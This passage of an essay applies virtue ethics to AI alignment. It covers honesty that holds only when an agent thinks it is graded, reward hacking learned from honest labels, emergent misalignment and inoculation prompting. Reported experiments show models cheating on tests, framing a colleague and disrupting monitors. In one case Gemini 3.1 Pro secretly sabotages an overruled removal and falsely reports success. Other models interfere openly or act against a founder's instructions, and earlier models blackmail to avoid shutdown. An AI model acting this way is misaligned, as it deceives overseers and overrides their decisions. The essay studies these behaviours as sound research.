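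*What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?*, an essay in *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics*, takes this further with the case of an unthinking robot that systematically produces good. Driver excludes the robot by requiring virtuous agents to be able to form intentions, but if it doesn't matter whether the intentions are good or bad, it is hard to see why an agent needs any. She can't defend the requirement by appealing to how people ordinarily use the word "virtue" while dismissing that usage when it excludes beating children for fun. This seems to be a serious problem for her account.

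Luck is another problem for Driver's definition. Hartman borrows an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Lucky is the only malicious person in his world. Lucky coughs whenever he starts to insult someone, and birds fly into the path of his bullets. His malice never harms anybody, so on Driver's definition malice isn't a vice in that world. Hartman would repair the definition by also counting a trait's effects in similar possible worlds, where the birds fly elsewhere. This fits the idea of a reliable disposition better, but it doesn't help with the Mutors, because the children's longer lives aren't a coincidence.

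Good motives aren't enough either. The *Oxford Studies* essay gives the examples of someone whose compassionate gifts of money keep her sister addicted, and of Mrs Malaprop, who may be fully motivated to be tactful but still offends people because tact is partly a skill. The essay proposes that objective reasons, mainly consequences, determine which traits are worth cultivating. A person has such a trait as a virtue only if she is moved by the reasons that make it worth cultivating. Helpfulness is worth cultivating because it benefits other people, so a helpful person has to care about benefiting them.

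### Huckleberry Finn

In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn protects Jim, who is escaping from slavery, although Huck believes he is doing wrong. If virtue requires knowing that one's act is right, Huck shows no virtue here. Most readers think better of him for protecting Jim, and Driver uses the case to argue that virtue doesn't require such knowledge.

But the case doesn't show that motives are irrelevant. Suppose a second Huck tells the same lies, but only to spite someone at home who wants Jim caught. Jim escapes either way. If that person began to hope for Jim's escape, the second Huck would have a reason to give Jim up, while the first would go on protecting him.

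Driver could reply that spite usually does harm, so it isn't a virtue even if it helps Jim. That gives the right answer about the second Huck, but only because spite usually has bad effects. In a society where spiteful people mostly ended up helping fugitives, her account would count spite as a virtue.

The *Oxford Studies* essay has a better explanation. Huck is virtuous to the extent that he is moved by the reasons for protecting his friend Jim, such as Jim's need to escape, even though he doesn't recognise them as moral reasons. On this view, being able to explain what is good about honesty is neither necessary nor sufficient for an agent to be honest.

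### Does a good motive make an agent more reliable?

Kant's practical argument might reconcile the two sides. Driver wants traits that systematically produce good, and perhaps only well-motivated agents reliably act well in new circumstances.

Suppose one AI agent answers honestly 95% of the time in every situation. Another is honest 99% of the time when it thinks a grader will score its answer, and 50% of the time otherwise. On average, the second agent gets the higher score on every test that it recognises as a test. If *g* is the share of all situations that look graded to it, its overall rate of honesty is

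0.99*g* + 0.5(1 − *g*) = 0.5 + 0.49*g*

If 40% of situations look graded, the second agent is honest 69.6% of the time. It is more honest overall than the first only if *g*, the share of situations that look graded, is above 0.45 ÷ 0.49, or about 92%. The late checkpoint of o3 was more like the second agent, because it kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed the grader rewarded.

Disguised tests would help a developer choose between the two agents. If the second agent fails to recognise a share *d* of the tests, its expected score is 0.99 − 0.49*d*, which falls below the first agent's 95% once *d* passes about 8%. If *d* is only slightly above 8%, the developer would need many tests to measure the difference.

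The example shows why it matters what an agent's honesty depends on, but not that reliability requires a good motive. The first agent might be honest out of mere habit. A third agent that wanted only high scores and believed graders saw everything it wrote could also be honest 99% of the time in every setting. Similarly, the *Oxford Studies* essay argues that if society consistently rewards good conduct and punishes bad, a thoroughly selfish person who looks after her long-term interests will consistently act well.

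So reliability gives us a reason to learn an agent's motives, because they help us predict what it will do in untested situations. Someone who thinks the third agent lacks the virtue of honesty needs a reason other than reliability, since that agent is the most reliable of the three as long as it keeps its belief about graders.

The essay distinguishes two ways of acting well without virtue. A person who would harm others to get what she wants, but never needs to, is only lucky. A scientist who wants fame but won't harm anyone to get it is minimally decent. The essay suggests that her good conduct may be more reliable than conduct that depends only on incentives, since it can continue when the incentives fail. An AI agent that wanted high scores but refused to deceive anyone to get them would be like this scientist, and might be safe for many purposes even if it had no virtues.

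### Do people have stable traits?

The first agent is equally honest in every situation, but it isn't clear that people are. In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris argues from psychological experiments that people seldom have broad traits such as general honesty or compassion. He thinks they are more likely to have narrow traits tied to particular circumstances. This challenge to traditional ideas about character is known as situationism.

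Situationists often cite an experiment by Darley and Batson (1973), reported in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*. They mention earlier work by Hartshorne and May, who found in 1928 that a person's honesty on one occasion poorly predicted their honesty on another. Darley and Batson's subjects were students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk in one building and then walked to another to record it. Some talks were about careers for seminary students, and others were about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured man after two religious officials have walked past him.

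Before each student set off, an assistant told him that he was late, that he should go straight over, or that he had a few minutes to spare. On the way he passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. According to The Duke Chronicle (2014), 16 of the 40 students offered some kind of help.

| What the assistant told the student | Offered help |
|---|---|
| He had a few minutes to spare | 63% |
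| He should go straight over | 45% |
| He was late | 10% |

The groups were small. The percentages and the total fit counts of 5 of 8, 10 of 22 and 1 of 10 students who helped, so one more helper among the late students would have doubled their rate. The effect of hurry was still statistically significant.

The topic of the talk made no significant difference to whether students helped. A questionnaire measuring whether they valued religion for itself or as a means to something else did not predict who would help either. This is some evidence against the importance of motives, but questionnaire answers may not reveal people's motives very well.

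*The Good Samaritan Experiment* (2008), a short blog post, doubts that the data support the finding that the topic of a student's talk did not affect whether the student helped. The sample was small. If 20 students had prepared each kind of talk and about 40% of all students helped, only a difference of about 30 percentage points or more between the two groups would have been statistically significant. The parable could therefore have had quite a large effect that the experiment did not detect.

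One reply from defenders of virtue is that the late students weren't necessarily unkind, since somebody was waiting for them. "Conflict, rather than callousness, can explain their failure to stop," as Right Attitudes (2015) puts it. Stanford SPARQ adds that people with time to spare notice more of what is around them. Hurry may therefore have masked the students' compassion, as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. This is a good excuse for students who didn't notice that the man might need help, but a weaker one for those who noticed and walked on, because someone with practical wisdom should see that a sick man matters more than arriving on time to make a recording.

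Another reply is that virtue is rare. Aristotle thought it took training from early youth, and an experiment in which most people fall short doesn't show that nobody can acquire it. This defends virtue as an ideal, but if few people have the virtue of honesty, that virtue isn't what keeps most shopkeepers honest, and reputation and the law may matter more.

A third reply is that one occasion reveals little about anyone's character. Suppose that people's honesty in any two situations has a correlation of only 0.2. Under standard statistical assumptions, their average honesty over 20 situations has a correlation with their average over another 20 of

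(20 × 0.2) ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.2) ≈ 0.83

People could therefore differ consistently in their average honesty even though a single act doesn't predict the next one well. But a stable average isn't the same as a firm character, because the second AI agent also has a stable average as long as the same share of situations look graded, and it is honest only half the time when it thinks nobody is grading it.

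Doris's idea of narrow traits fits that agent well, since it is honest when graded. If many people also have traits like this, an AI that learned to behave as people do wouldn't automatically become honest in general.

### Virtue as a target for AI

Researchers have often suggested that machines should have virtues, but few have tried to build such machines. *Artificial virtuous agents* (Stenseke, 2021) cites a survey of more than 50 attempts to build ethical machines, none of which focused mainly on virtue ethics. Rules and numerical goals are easier to program than virtues. But Stenseke thinks virtue suits machine learning, because people become virtuous through experience of particular cases and neural networks also learn from examples. Different machines would need different virtues, since a companion robot for old people and a self-driving car have different jobs. Stenseke also accepts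 that designers would have to give up trying to reproduce everything virtue ethics says about human beings.

Richard Ngo's post *Aligning to Virtues* compares virtues with three other targets for AI developers. An AI that tries to bring about the best consequences has an incentive to gain power. Strict rules are often too restrictive or too permissive. An AI that obeys its users may help them harm other people. Ngo would prefer politicians with integrity and kindness to politicians who fit any of the other three targets, and suggests that the same may be true of AI.

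Honesty illustrates the advantage of virtues over rules. An AI with a rule against lying could still mislead people by choosing its words carefully, whereas an honest one would try to make sure they understood it correctly. Ngo also expects virtues to be hard to remove, because it is easier to talk yourself into a white lie if you are weighing consequences than if you are strongly committed to honesty.

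Ngo thinks it could be an advantage that advanced AI systems will know a lot about their circumstances. A virtuous system could, for example, consider whether an instruction had gone to one copy of it or to many. But one commenter points out that developers need tests in which a model believes that a danger is real. A virtuous model would behave well even if it recognized the test, but developers don't know before testing whether the model is virtuous. It could be like the agent that is honest only when graded.

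Other commenters question the target itself. One asks who a kind AI should be kind to, and what a dutiful one owes its duty to. People may agree more about virtues than about other values partly because the words for virtues are vague. Another asks whether anyone would want an AI in charge of air safety if it was devoted to honesty and fairness but didn't think hard about consequences. A third replies that an AI that cared only about preventing crashes would destroy all the planes. Neither example is a fair test, because practical wisdom includes thinking about consequences, and a sensible concern for consequences includes more than crashes.

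A different commenter argues that developers can't install a virtue, because an agent has to choose its virtues for itself. On this view, an agent with integrity would resist the attempt, and in an agent without integrity the virtue would be meaningless. This seems too strong, because Aristotle says that lawmakers make citizens good by forming habits in them, and nobody chooses their own upbringing. On his account, an agent's honesty depends on whether it now chooses honest acts for their own sake. Developers may already be trying something like this, since another commenter describes the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models as a virtue ethics document.

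### Does a virtue give an agent a motive?

In a 2025 online discussion of virtue-driven agents, a critic raised a more basic objection. An agent that pursues an outcome has a general way of turning intelligence into action, which is to predict the result of each possible action and choose the action with the best result. The critic could find no equivalent for virtue, and suspected that a virtue is just the policy that some motive produces. To program a loyal friend, one would have to write a response to each situation a friend might face, so the work would grow with the number of situations.

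A defender answered that practical wisdom uses intelligence to work out what loyalty requires. The critic replied that the defender still hadn't explained how an agent gets from its predictions to a choice. The defender also claimed that anything that makes decisions has an implicit utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the agent prefers it. But if we infer that function from an agent's behaviour, we can mistake the agent's errors for preferences. Suppose virtue consisted in eating ice cream, and an agent walked past a shop because it didn't realise the shop sold any. The inferred function would favour walking past, so a more intelligent agent that went in would get a lower score.

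An example from the discussion shows how a virtue differs from a goal. Suppose an agent has to keep an accurate log of a room's temperature. If its goal is for the log to match the temperature, it can write 20 degrees and then cool the room to 20. An agent with the relevant virtue would record the actual temperature. This is difficult to express as a goal, because the agent mustn't treat adjusting the log and adjusting the room as equally good ways to make them match.

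The objection is reasonable for programs that people write by hand. It is weaker for neural networks, which can learn from examples without anyone listing every situation. Grietzer's two-part function is also one explicit procedure for choosing virtuous acts. The objection applies more to Driver's definition than to Aristotle's. If a virtue is any trait with good effects, calling an agent virtuous doesn't tell us what moves it. Aristotle's definition includes a motive, since his honest person chooses honesty for its own sake. If she tells a customer something true and sees that he has misunderstood it, she will try to correct him, even if she has never been in that situation.

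The remaining difficulty is how an agent acquires such a motive. Aristotle relies on practice, but he notes that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. Practice under a grader can also go wrong. Suppose the toy update is applied to two patterns of honesty, the always-95% pattern and the one that depends on being graded, with a reward of 1 for each honest answer. Every training answer looks graded, so the second pattern earns 0.99 on average and the first earns 0.95. Starting from a probability of 1%, the second pattern would become as likely as the first after ln 99 ÷ 0.04, or about 115 rounds, even though the grader rewarded only honest answers.

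## Same rewarded behaviour, different dispositions

Something like the toy example of honesty under a grader can happen in a real language model. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) trained a model only on correct results, and it became more inclined to cheat.

### Correct results and a stronger tendency to cheat

The model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI. It had to write short programs, and each problem came with a few test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass all the tests only by treating the wrong one as a special case, which the researchers counted as a hack. Azarbal and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

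1. They asked the model for solutions under a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the user's message. This one told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing.
2. They removed every solution that hacked.
3. They trained the model on the rest, with the system prompt deleted.

Under the system prompt, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers generated ten solutions to each problem so they could usually find an honest one, and ended up with 146 honest solutions. A second language model identified the hacks, and Azarbal then read many of the solutions and removed two or three hacks it had missed.

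The training was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce chosen examples. The model received no score, but keeping only honest solutions has much the same effect as using an error-free grader that rewards them.

The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. A copy trained on honest solutions with the system prompt left in place hacked less often than it had before training.

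The researchers think this happened because training also reinforced the reasoning behind the solutions. Each example contained the model's written reasoning as well as its program. In this reasoning, the model mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noticed that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers and saw that a test expected 20 where the right answer was 0. It considered adding a special case, then wrote the correct program. Training on this example makes the correct program more likely, but it also makes the model more likely to consider special cases when nobody has suggested them.

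A calculation shows how the second effect could outweigh the first. Suppose a model hacks only if it first considers hacking. Its hacking rate is then the share of problems on which it considers hacking, multiplied by the share of those on which it goes ahead. In the invented figures below, training on honest solutions always lowers the share on which it goes ahead from 40% to 20%. Deleting the prompt also raises the share on which it considers hacking.

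| | Before training | Prompt kept | Prompt deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model that rarely considers hacking** | 10% × 40% = 4% | 10% × 20% = 2% | 50% × 20% = 10% |
| **Model that often considers hacking** | 80% × 40% = 32% | 80% × 20% = 16% | 90% × 20% = 18% |

The results for other OpenAI models fit this pattern. Azarbal and colleagues trained them on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions. After training with the prompt deleted, GPT-4o hacked more than it had before training, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked a lot from the start, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after training with the prompt kept.

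These results also count against a rival explanation, subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. The researchers would not expect this to work between different base models, so it can't be the whole explanation, though it may have added to the effect in GPT-4o-mini.

Turner sees the experiment as support for his earlier argument that reward strengthens whatever internal processes led to the rewarded behaviour. One reader objected that it supports a narrower claim. Training on a line of reasoning clearly makes a model more likely to write it, but training makes whatever change most easily raises the probability of that text, and this change need not strengthen the process that first produced it. The objection seems right. Several readers also proposed training on the programs without the reasoning. If hacking still rose, the written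 reasoning couldn't be the cause. The researchers agreed that the test would be valuable.

Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. They put the idea of hacking into the reasoning themselves, and confirmed the effect only on this task and a multiple-choice version of it. But one example is enough to refute the claim that correctly judging every result determines what disposition a model acquires.

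### Cheating on tests and other misconduct

Training can also affect behaviour that isn't graded. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

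In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). The models first learned about three ways of cheating, either from a prompt or from invented documents: making every comparison in a test come out as equal, ending the program before the test ran, and altering the testing software's report. The researchers then trained them on coding tasks where these methods worked. Models that adopted the methods also misbehaved in unrelated tests, including some where they could disrupt a monitoring system or frame a colleague.

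This was a developer's report about its own models and training tasks, which outsiders can't inspect. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, therefore rebuilt the experiment at the UK government's AI Security Institute with models anyone can download. They used two sizes each of Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, and competition programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them.

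When a prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. When the models instead got their knowledge of the cheats from about 70,000 invented documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat but neither GPT-OSS model did. The table gives the share of misaligned responses from the Olmo models after training with the documents. The overall score is an average across several tests.

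| Model | Overall score | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% | 2.7% |

Most of the misconduct came from one test, in which the model could frame a colleague. Golechha and colleagues compared these models with controls that had the same training but couldn't cheat. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because its control had also become slightly misaligned. In two of the four models, the documents had raised the misalignment score before any reinforcement learning, an effect Anthropic had not found. The experiment therefore reproduced the cheating reliably but the wider misconduct only partly.

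One possible reason is that the models memorised the cheats, since there were only three to learn. A reader found some support for this by deleting the written reasoning of one of the published models and having it continue from there. It still cheated in 20 out of 20 attempts. This looks like the trained habits described earlier, and there is less reason to expect a habit of typing one particular command to affect how a model treats colleagues.

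Some training runs penalised models for moving too far from the original model. Under a higher penalty, the Olmo models more often cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Golechha and colleagues saw more misalignment where the reasoning discussed the cheat openly. They suggest that cheating without discussing it may reflect memorisation, but they compared only a few runs and didn't claim to have established the cause.

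The model being trained also matters. In the fine-tuning experiments in EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, GPT-OSS models generalised hacking to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on hacks that did minor harm raised the rate of successful hacking from 28% to 78% on tasks involving serious harm. After training only on tasks without oversight, the rate of hacking that required the model to evade oversight rose from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4.1-mini. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the figures may overstate how far the tendency would spread in ordinary use.

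### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Anthropic also tried telling models during training that cheating was acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but showed substantially less misconduct elsewhere. In this technique, called inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when people use the model.

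A student who looks up answers in an open-book exam does what a cheat does in an ordinary exam, but doesn't get used to breaking rules. Similarly, a model that special-cases tests with permission may learn how to do so without learning to disregard what people want.

Two papers from October 2025 share the title *Inoculation Prompting*. In the first, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model learns both habits. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it later answered in Spanish with hardly any capitals.

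Tan and colleagues then used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" while training models on insecure code, on reward hacking, and on unpopular tastes in art and music, which also cause some emergent misalignment. In all three cases, emergent misalignment fell substantially, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour. Training on the same insecure code therefore produced different wider dispositions depending on whether the instruction was included.

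They suggest that the instruction works by making the training examples less surprising. In the simplest case, a model chooses between two responses. A step of supervised training raises the log-odds of the response in the example by an amount proportional to

1 − *p*

where *p* is the probability the model already gives that response. If a normally helpful model gives a malicious response a probability of 2%, this factor is 0.98. If an instruction to be malicious raises the probability to 95%, the factor is 0.05, so the first push towards malice is about a twentieth as large. These figures are invented, but they show why an accurate instruction could leave the model with less to learn.

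Two further results support this explanation. An instruction with similar wording that didn't mention the flaws in the code had no protective effect. Tan and colleagues also taught a model two arbitrary associations, that "Alice" answers in capitals and that "Bob" answers in Spanish. Instructions that relied on these associations inoculated the model only after it had learned them.

In the other paper, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings, including coding. They trained a small model, Qwen 2 7B, entirely on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote better programs after training than before. It had probably learned from the examples to follow instructions and write valid code, but not to hard-code answers.

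Wichers and colleagues also found that instructions which produced more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the Qwen model hack before training, yet they still protected it, which doesn't fit easily with the explanation based on surprise. Perhaps the instructions made hacking more likely, but still too rare to appear in the samples.

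The method has several practical weaknesses:

- Developers must know which behaviour they want to prevent.
- Small changes in wording can matter. In a test of whether models agree with users' mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".
- Preliminary experiments suggest that protection may weaken as training continues.
- In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave on request.

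Inoculation also makes one of Azarbal and colleagues' results less striking. They report that training on honest solutions with the prompt deleted produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the prompt kept. But the prompt asked for hacking, so keeping it in effect inoculated the second model, which probably hacked less than it would have after ordinary training on hacks. Training on hacks with the prompt deleted produced the most hacking of all.

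Anthropic tested inoculation prompting in reinforcement learning, but neither paper called *Inoculation Prompting* did. Golechha and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, training Olmo 7B in six runs with different instructions. Some instructions asked for or allowed cheating, and others forbade it or called it misaligned. The model learned to cheat in every run, soonest when the instruction asked it to. But the highest rates of framing a colleague and disrupting a monitor came from runs with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic's result would predict.

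When a reader asked what to conclude from this, given the low rates of misconduct in most of the tests and the wide margins of error, Golechha and colleagues replied that it was hard to conclude much. They had also used a training penalty that they later associated with less emergent misalignment, so inoculation may have had little to prevent. The experiment therefore neither confirms Anthropic's result nor shows that it was wrong.

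### A disposition with a new trigger

Even when inoculation works, the unwanted disposition may remain. Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested them under various system prompts. The copies gave misaligned answers even when the system prompt was harmless, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and copies trained on secure code did not do so under the same prompts.

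The clearest case involves a model that learned to impersonate Hitler. The training data included about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched facts about Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner. Those 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, a model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time.

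Dubiński and colleagues trained ten more copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of them almost never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but did so nearly 100% of the time when the researchers restored the instruction. Some also did so when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite but shares several words. A different inoculation prompt worked better, and the impersonation returned only under prompts very close to it.

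In these experiments, inoculation seems to have changed what triggers the disposition. A model that becomes malicious only when it reads certain words has a different disposition from both a model that is always malicious and one that never is. An evaluator who didn't try those words couldn't distinguish it from a model that is never malicious.

Anthropic's models may have been less exposed to this problem, because in reinforcement learning a model trains on its own responses. Dubiński and colleagues tried to approximate this by having GPT-4.1 give deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions and then training it on those answers. Under the exact inoculation prompt, it later gave misaligned answers to about 12% of unrelated questions, compared with about 22% for a copy trained on another model's wrong answers. It gave no misaligned answers under prompts with similar wording or the opposite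 meaning. Training on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem too, but didn't remove it. All these experiments used supervised training, so they raise a doubt about Anthropic's models without testing them.

### Training character directly

Developers can try to train good dispositions directly, rather than hoping they will accompany good results. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the character Anthropic wants them to have. It favours good judgement over strict rules, but also sets some fairly definite standards. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) quotes lines from it against sabotaging assigned tasks and deceiving the people in charge, and one in favour of "behaving consistently, whether or not you think you're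 being tested or observed".

The AI developer Anthropic says it has made substantial progress against the misconduct found in its own earlier tests, in which models blackmailed someone to avoid being shut down. Anthropic already knew about those scenarios, so new ones are a better test of whether good conduct carries over.

Lynch and colleagues provide some, although their test isn't independent either, since two of the five researchers work at Anthropic. In one simulation, an AI agent helps a research team that is about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that this would stop the model from withdrawing its consent, and the team has overruled the objection. The agent can carry out the work, refuse, interfere openly, or interfere in secret. Each model went through the simulation 20 times, and another AI model classified the results.

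| Model | Runs with open interference | Runs with secret interference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 |

In one of its secret interventions, Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data that controlled the removal with zeros and reported that the run had succeeded. It admitted this only when the project leader asked directly. Lynch and colleagues note that Google has published no document comparable to Claude's constitution. But Gemini 3.5 Flash, also from Google, never interfered in secret, and neither did GPT-5.5. No model in the comparison was trained both with and without a constitution, so the results can't show whether the constitution kept the Claude models honest.

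The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look, because a count of zero in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers developed the scenario partly by trying it on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the figures to rank models.

The open interference is harder to judge. A model that blocks the work and tells the team deceives nobody, but it overrides a decision that wasn't its to make. A preference for judgement over rules may make this more likely, because a model with good values could decide that the welfare concern was serious enough to justify acting. Five Claude models intervened between 2 and 13 times in 20 runs each, so whatever training they shared didn't give them a single policy on when to defer.

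The same model can also act very differently in repeated runs of one scenario. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assist the founder of a fictional company, who was hiding a $35,000 payment to himself from his investors. In one run, it sent misleading notices and deleted the record of the payment, but refused to falsify board minutes. In another, it refused to send the notices. In a third, it sent them, then discovered stronger evidence and secretly warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Each run contains something an honest assistant might do, but together the runs don't suggest a firm character in Aristotle's sense.

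Outside researchers have tested a more modest kind of values training. Dubiński and colleagues took GPT-4o models that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. The misalignment almost disappeared when the models were asked ordinary questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in the form of Python code, 0.41% were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without that prompt. The good conduct therefore mostly carried over to the coding format.

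Good conduct carried over much less well when a single training set mixed good and bad examples. Trained on 20% insecure code and 80% good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions but to 22.3% of questions in the coding format. Most of the good conduct it learned seems to have applied only to prompts that looked like conversation.

Golechha and colleagues added short statements to the prompts of an Olmo 32B model that had learned to cheat. Telling the model that it was being evaluated reduced its misconduct more than telling it to act ethically did. The differences and samples were small, but the result suggests that the model's good behaviour depended more on whether it thought someone was checking than on a commitment to ethics.

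They also raise the possibility that character training could make emergent misalignment worse. In their view, a model becomes broadly misaligned when it moves from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model", and a model with little sense of who it is may be less likely to do so. Character training might strengthen that sense of self, so that cheating on tests would affect the rest of the model's conduct more. Researchers could test this hypothesis by training only one of two copies of an open model to have a definite character, then giving both the same coding tasks and the same rewards for cheating.
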